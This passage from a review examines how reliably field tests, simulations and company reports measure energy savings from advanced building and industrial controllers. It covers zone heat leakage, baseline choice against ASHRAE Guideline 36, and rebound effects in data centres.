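Only 13 of the 104 papers mention the cost of achieving the savings. One team needed 239 person-days to install model predictive control in a commercial building. At an assumed $800 a day, that is about $190,000, close to the $200,000 assumed for the data centre in the earlier payback example. Another team spent $975 on control hardware and $7,330 on instruments to measure the result. Plant operators who want a trustworthy figure should budget for measuring instruments from the start.

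### Heat from the room next door

*Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings* (Khabbazi and Kircher, 2026) examines how much a test in part of a building can exaggerate savings. It simulates a building with two heated zones over five cold days in Indiana. An advanced controller ran zone 1, a quarter of the floor area, and mostly kept it cooler than usual. Heating zone 1 cost $8.34 instead of $10.17, an apparent saving of $1.83, or 18%. But heat flowed in from zone 2, raising that zone's heating cost by $1.21. The whole building therefore saved only $0.62, about 1.5% of its heating cost.

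The arithmetic is simple if zone 1 stays 2 °C cooler for all 120 hours. Its outside walls pass 45 W for each degree of temperature difference, so it loses 10.8 kWh less heat to the outdoors (45 × 2 × 120 ÷ 1,000). Its inside walls pass 90 W per degree, so it also takes 21.6 kWh from zone 2. The zone's own heating falls by the sum of the two, 32.4 kWh, but only the first 10.8 kWh is a saving. With steady prices, the general formula is:

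false saving ÷ real saving = heat flow per degree to the neighbours ÷ heat flow per degree to the outdoors

The ratio here is 90 ÷ 45 = 2, so two-thirds of the apparent saving is false. A room with no outside walls loses no heat to the outdoors, so its entire apparent saving is false.

Khabbazi and Kircher also show how to calculate the real saving without an energy baseline, using the zones' temperatures and the heat flow through their walls. This still depends on estimates, because engineers rarely know exactly how much heat passes through a wall and have to estimate what the temperature would have been under the old controller. The method is useful mainly as a check on the metered figure.

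If an optimiser controls four of the ten cooling units in a server room, the other six may work harder to make up for cooling the four no longer provide. Metering only the four would then overstate the saving, so the engineers should meter all ten.

### A comparison with good modern rules

The choice of baseline controller can change a result more than measurement error can. In *Energy performance evaluation of the ASHRAE Guideline 36 control*, Yoon, Amasyali and colleagues (2024) tested three controllers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory's commercial building test facility in Tennessee: a conventional controller, one that used reinforcement learning, and one that followed ASHRAE's Guideline 36, a set of standard rules written to save energy. They also used a calibrated model of the building to estimate how much energy each would use in a year.

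| Reduction compared with the conventional controller | Field tests | Modelled year |
|---|---|---|
| Guideline 36 rules | 45% | 42% |
| Reinforcement learning | 66% | 54% |

In the modelled year, the rules used 58 units of energy for every 100 under the conventional controller, and reinforcement learning used 46. Reinforcement learning therefore saved 54% compared with the conventional controller and 21% compared with the rules (12 ÷ 58). A vendor could truthfully advertise either figure, but 21% is the relevant one for an owner who could install the rules instead. The rules alone achieve more than three-quarters of the total reduction.

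The field results give a larger advantage over the rules, 38% (21 ÷ 55). The three field tests were separate, so differences in weather could explain part of this. The modelled year is probably the better guide, although it is a simulation, however well calibrated, of one test building.

*Enter the AHU (36th Chamber of ASHRAE)*, a field study of 17 projects that used Guideline 36, reports that owners of existing buildings have been slow to make this cheaper improvement, although experts regard it as best practice. Part of the reason is that owners lack credible field evidence for the guideline's rules too.

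### Results that companies report

Evidence from process plants comes mostly from the companies that sell or use the systems. Engineer Live's *AI agency* describes reinforcement learning controllers at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, supplied by the Japanese automation company Yokogawa. They control the unit that removes acid gases from natural gas with a liquid called amine, which steam regenerates for reuse. The reported reductions are 10–15% in amine and steam use and about 5% in electricity use.

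The article calls these results preliminary and doesn't explain the baseline. This is a serious gap because the unit's steam use depends on how much acid gas arrives in the feed. If the acid gas fell by 10% between the two periods, steam use could fall by a similar amount under any controller. Steam use per tonne of acid gas removed would resolve much of this uncertainty.

CemNet, a cement-industry news site, reports a smaller saving at a Nippon Steel cement plant in Muroran, Japan. After the Swiss company ABB installed a system that combines model predictive control with AI, the heat used per tonne of product fell by 2.2%. Measuring heat per tonne removes the effect of making less cement. Free lime, which is lime that has not reacted, also fell. A kiln that saved fuel by running too cool would normally leave more free lime, so the saving probably didn't come from underburning the product.

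A saving of 2.2% is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. If a kiln's monthly heat use per tonne has a standard deviation of 3%, comparing six months before with six months after gives a standard error of 1.7 percentage points. Comparing two years before with two years after would reduce that to 0.9. CemNet gives neither the length of the comparison nor the kiln's normal variation.

Neither article mentions a check by anyone outside the companies involved. Google's 2016 claim of a 40% cut in cooling energy has the same weakness. The results may all be correct, but readers can't confirm them. A plant operator who wants to use such a figure in a business case could ask the supplier for the hourly data, or tie part of the payment to the saving an independent engineer measures.

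The table lists the results in this section from the strongest evidence to the weakest.

| Result | Reported saving | Compared with | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google and Trane trial (Luo and colleagues) | 9% and 13% of chiller-plant energy | Retuned rules | Alternating days for three months, within weather and load bands | One season, and a test by the developers |
| Review of field tests (Khabbazi and colleagues) | 15% of energy and 13% of cost in commercial buildings | Many different controllers | 28 commercial tests that met basic conditions | Mixed baselines and possibly unpublished failures |
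| Oak Ridge test (Yoon and colleagues) | 21% of heating and cooling energy | Good modern rules | The same building with three controllers | The yearly figure comes from a model |
| Muroran cement kiln (CemNet) | 2.2% of heat per tonne | Not stated | Adjusted for output, with better product quality | A small change with no margin of error |
| Fadhili gas plant (Engineer Live) | 10–15% of amine and steam, about 5% of electricity | Not stated | A working process plant | Preliminary, with no adjustment for the feed |

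### How much of the data-centre research is simulation

In a preprint, Ullah and colleagues classified 63 papers on data-centre energy, 28 of which proposed a way to control cooling or computing work. Of those 28, 18 tested the method only in simulation, two used test hardware or a field trial, three used working data centres, and five were analytical or measurement studies. None of the 28 counted the water used, the carbon emitted in making the equipment, or any extra demand that the savings might create.

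These counts are rough. One person classified the papers using only their abstracts, so a study that discusses water only in its main text would be counted as ignoring it. Each of the 20 searches also returned at most ten papers. Ullah and colleagues put the share of simulation-only studies at 64%, with a 95% interval of 46–82%. Most of this research therefore probably stays in simulation, but the interval extends below 50%, so this isn't certain. The small number of real tests is consistent with what Khabbazi and colleagues found for buildings.

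Ullah and colleagues also cite a review in which reported savings ranged from 5% to 90% for simple rules of thumb and from 2% to 89% for machine learning. It is hard to tell from ranges this wide which method is better. A study that counts only the fans, and compares them with fans at full speed, can easily report 80%, while a study that measures a whole site against a baseline of well-tuned controls might report 2% for an equally good controller. Two percentages are comparable only if they cover the same equipment and use the same kind of baseline.

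### Rebound

Even a correctly measured saving can shrink later, because cheaper energy services encourage people to use more of them. Economists call this rebound. Ullah and colleagues write the net saving as:

net saving = [E(old, D) − E(new, D)] − [E(new, D′) − E(new, D)]

D′ = D × (1 + εδ)

E is the site's energy use under the old or new controller, D is the present demand for computing, and D′ is the new demand. The first bracket is the saving that studies normally report, with demand held constant. The second is the energy used to meet the extra demand. δ is the fraction by which computing becomes cheaper, and ε is the elasticity, the percentage by which demand rises when the price falls by 1%.

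Suppose a site uses 100 GWh a year and the optimiser saves 5 GWh. If computing also becomes 5% cheaper and the elasticity is 0.5, demand rises by 2.5%. If energy use rises in proportion to demand, the site then uses about 97.4 GWh (95 × 1.025). The net saving is about 2.6 GWh, roughly half the original.

That example assumes that the cost of computing falls by the same percentage as energy use. But a data centre also pays for computers, buildings and staff. If energy is a fifth of the total cost, a 5% energy saving makes computing only 1% cheaper, and demand rises by 0.5%. The site then uses about 95.5 GWh, for a net saving of about 4.5 GWh.

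The elasticity would have to be about 1.05 in the first case and 5.3 in the second for the whole saving to disappear. Nobody knows the true value. Ullah and colleagues could not estimate it from any of the papers they examined, and they recommend calculating the result for a range of values. If the operator keeps the saving as profit instead of lowering its prices, customers have no new reason to buy more.

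Rebound can be much stronger where the electricity supply limits a site's output. In the 10 MW data centre, the optimiser cuts total draw from 11.2 MW to 11.02 MW. If the grid connection allows only 11.2 MW and customers are waiting, the operator will probably use the spare 0.18 MW to run more computers and cool them. The site then does 1.6% more computing on the same electricity, so the main meter shows no saving even though the optimiser worked as intended.
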